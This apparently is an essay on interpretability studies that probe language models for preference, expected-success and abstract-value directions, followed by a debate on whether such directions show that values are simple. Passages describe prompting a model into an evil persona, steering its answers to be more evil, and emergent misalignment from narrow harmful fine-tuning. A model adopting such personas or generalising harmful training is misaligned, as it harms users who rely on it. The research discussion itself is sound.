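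They tested this with 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They filled the model's turn with a response that carried out the task, and they read the probe there, first with the default assistant persona and then with a prompt that made the model play an evil character. As a control, they fitted a second probe to a separate text-embedding model reading the same conversations. The table gives the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

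| Persona | Probe on Gemma | Probe on text-embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

In Gemma, the same direction scored harmful tasks lower under the assistant persona and higher under the evil one. The control moved the same way, but by 2.2 points compared with 5.7, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the shift, but it doesn't explain the change of sign.

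The direction also influenced the model's choices. Adding it to one task's hidden states and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99% as the strength varied. Under the evil persona, adding it to open-ended conversations made the model's answers more evil. The direction seems to represent something like "what this character favours".

Different characters share this direction only partly. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than using the assistant's preferences as the prediction. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes a sadistic character for whom the assistant's probe failed (correlation −0.16), while a probe fitted to a villain's preferences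 reached 0.68.

The earlier report also includes a probe on a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. The probe predicted the chat model's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, although the pretrained model had no assistant persona whose preferences it could represent. The report leaves two explanations open. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what any character in a text wants, since that helps predict what the character will do. Or it may produce complicated descriptive features that happen to match the chat model's preferences.

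A direction of this kind can't measure worth by itself. Its reading for a poison recipe depends on which character the model is playing, even though the character doesn't affect whether the recipe is a good thing to write.

### A "value axis" for expected success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" to mean expected reward. They looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model is to succeed at what it is doing.

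Jiang and colleagues generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player writes after working out the criterion, averaged the hidden states after the words that satisfy it, and subtracted the average of the hidden states before those words. The result is the "value axis". For 25 new criteria, it distinguished tokens after success from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95. The tokens after success always come later in the paragraph, so position may explain part of this figure.

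Tests on other tasks are better evidence. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, readings were higher when the model was more confident in its answer, and they dropped just before it wrote "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing the hidden states up the axis made the model change its approach less often and add fewer comments to its code, while pushing them down had the opposite effects.

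Correct programs also had higher readings on the axis than versions with bugs. But one of the clearest differences, 0.69 standard deviations, came from replacing variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read but not wrong. Ordinary bugs were harder to distinguish from correct code. The axis seems to respond to how orderly code looks as well as to whether it works.

Jiang and colleagues also trained models to pick a particular word from lists. When the model itself produced the word, the share of trials in which it had the highest reading among the options rose from 21% to 36% after training. The share didn't rise when the word appeared in the user's message, and raising the word's reading there didn't make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is.

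The real prompts with the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, while requests to extract a number from a passage and return it in a fixed format had some of the highest. Extracting a number is easy to get right, but that doesn't make it worth more than a synopsis of a ballet. A model could also have a very high reading while writing a competent but worthless poem.

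### Probes for abstract values

A text can also be about a value. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for ten concepts in six open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. The concepts were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each one, GPT-4o wrote 800 short explanations, half of them relevant to the concept, and rated the relevance of every token from 0 to 6. The probes, which were fitted to these ratings, worked best in the middle layers.

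The probes also worked on concrete stories. A curiosity probe, for example, should respond to a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, even if the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, stories and written reasoning about decisions scored higher on the probe for their concept than on the other probes. Three newer language models rated the stories independently, and their ratings largely agreed with the probes. GPT-4o produced the labels and other language models checked them, so these results show agreement between models and are only indirect evidence about people.

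Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states changed the models' decisions and their judgements of whether an event involved the concept, but not their judgements of the abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts act as stable anchors in the model. A simpler possibility is that the abstract cases were too clear for the models' judgements to change. For the events, Zhang and colleagues left out cases where the model was already very sure. An edit that raises a probability from 50% to 73% raises one of 99% only to 99.6%, so the same edit would barely change the model's judgement of an explanation written to be plainly about curiosity.

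These probes detect part of what a text means, in the sense of what it is about, but they don't evaluate the text. A satire of patriotism and a national anthem could both get high patriotism scores, and a story about curiosity may be excellent or dull. A text can also mean something to a particular reader. A plain poem about a farm may matter a great deal to someone who grew up there, but the poem's hidden states can't reflect this unless the prompt describes the reader.

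### The argument about goodness directions

Several of these experiments found a single direction that works for many different texts. Users of LessWrong, an internet forum with many discussions of AI, discussed whether this shows that human values are simple. The exchange began with the post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, about how many examples a learner needs to infer someone's values from their behaviour.

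The post applies a theorem by Abbeel and Ng, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation. To do nearly as well as the person who demonstrates the behaviour, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε is the shortfall the learner may have, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ determines how far ahead rewards count. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10. The post's conclusion is that people's values can be learned only if they have few dimensions, and that evolution may have ensured this by controlling motivation through a few simple channels in the brain.

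The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, but a learner might manage with far fewer. It also assumes that the learner already has the features and needs to find only their weights.

A commenter offered a second argument based on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. A few directions in the hidden states often control the general behaviour, so the commenter inferred that a very small part of the model's representation underlies its understanding of morality.

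Another commenter objected that the numbers making up such a direction only point to an understanding of goodness that the model already has, and don't describe goodness itself. A model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but an alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing about them from that direction's coordinates.

The first commenter agreed that the understanding is in the weights but replied that it must still be limited in size. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights takes up 8 gigabytes and contains a great deal besides ethics, so some decent approximation of goodness fits into 8 gigabytes or less. A third position was that human values aren't particularly simple, but aren't so large that they use up all the brain's spare capacity.

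### A measure and a definition

The objection about elephants is correct, and it applies to every linear probe. A probe with 4,096 weights of two bytes each takes up 8 kilobytes, about a millionth of the 8-gigabyte model. It can be that small because the model computes the hidden states it uses, and the same weights would usually be useless on the hidden states of an unrelated model. Similarly, k in the theorem is the number of weights and leaves out whatever it takes to compute the features.

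We also can't infer much from the direction being one-dimensional, because a direction can represent even a property that is complicated to compute. For example, recording whether a mathematical proof is valid takes only one bit, but checking the proof may take months.

The reply about size is also correct. Anyone who has the model and the direction can reproduce the ranking of texts that they give, so

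length of a description of the ranking ≤ size of the model + size of the direction

apart from a short program to run the model. But 8 gigabytes is room for the text of more than 10,000 novels, so the bound is compatible with values that are very complicated. The commenter wanted to know what fraction of the weights deals with goodness, which would give a tighter bound. That fraction may be hard to define, because judging whether an action is good draws on much of what the model has learned about pain, promises and people.

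The two sides are therefore discussing different quantities. A direction can be a short description of values for someone who already has the model, even if the full description is long for someone who doesn't. The first length matters for practical work, and emergent misalignment is evidence about it. If one direction affects code, medical advice and political opinions together, a few well-chosen examples may be enough to change a model's behaviour in all three. Emergent misalignment doesn't show how many examples it would take to teach values to a learner that starts with no understanding of people.

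The first commenter also guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people evaluate actions. A researcher could measure this, but a direction's share of the variation may be a poor guide to its importance. The post cites an experiment in which four directions with about 15% of the total variation reproduced nearly all of the effect of preference training. Similarly, if most of the actions in a dataset are ordinary kindnesses and cruelties, a direction that matters only for hard choices between two duties will account for little of the variation.

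An alien given the model and the direction could sort texts into good and bad without understanding either word. It would have a measure of goodness, or at least of what the model represents as good, but no definition. A mercury thermometer similarly measures temperature without defining it. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the thermometer fails below that point, and we can tell that it fails because physics defines temperature independently of mercury. A measure needs to be right only over the range in which people use it, while a definition also applies to cases outside that range.

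There is no independent definition of a poem's quality that could show where a probe fails, so the only check is further judgement by readers with more time, knowledge or experience than the original raters. These readers can identify a particular mistake, such as overrating poems that rhyme, without defining good poetry, just as people could recognise a broken thermometer before anyone had a theory of heat.

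### The model's evaluation and a correct one

Even if a direction represents a model's evaluation perfectly, that evaluation might be wrong. Suppose someone trained a language model only on texts from a society that approved of slavery. The model could have a clear goodness direction that generalises to new topics and changes the model's choices when a researcher edits it, yet owning slaves might score as good along that direction. Experiments on the hidden states could all succeed without revealing the mistake. To find it, a researcher would need moral arguments or testimony from people whom the texts left out.

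The 8-gigabyte bound on what the model and the direction compute doesn't show that they approximate goodness either, since the same bound would apply to the model trained on texts in favour of slavery. Calling the result a decent approximation requires comparing it with judgements from outside the model. The wellbeing experiment compared it with ordinary people's views of what is pleasant, and the best direction disagreed with them on about a quarter of the pairs.

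Looking inside a model can still expose some errors. A poem's worth doesn't depend on the model's persona or on whether a developer started from Llama or Gemma. If a probe's ranking of poems changes with either, at least one of the rankings is wrong, or the poems are too close for a ranking to mean much. A ranking that stays the same could still be wrong, because models trained on similar texts may share the same bias.
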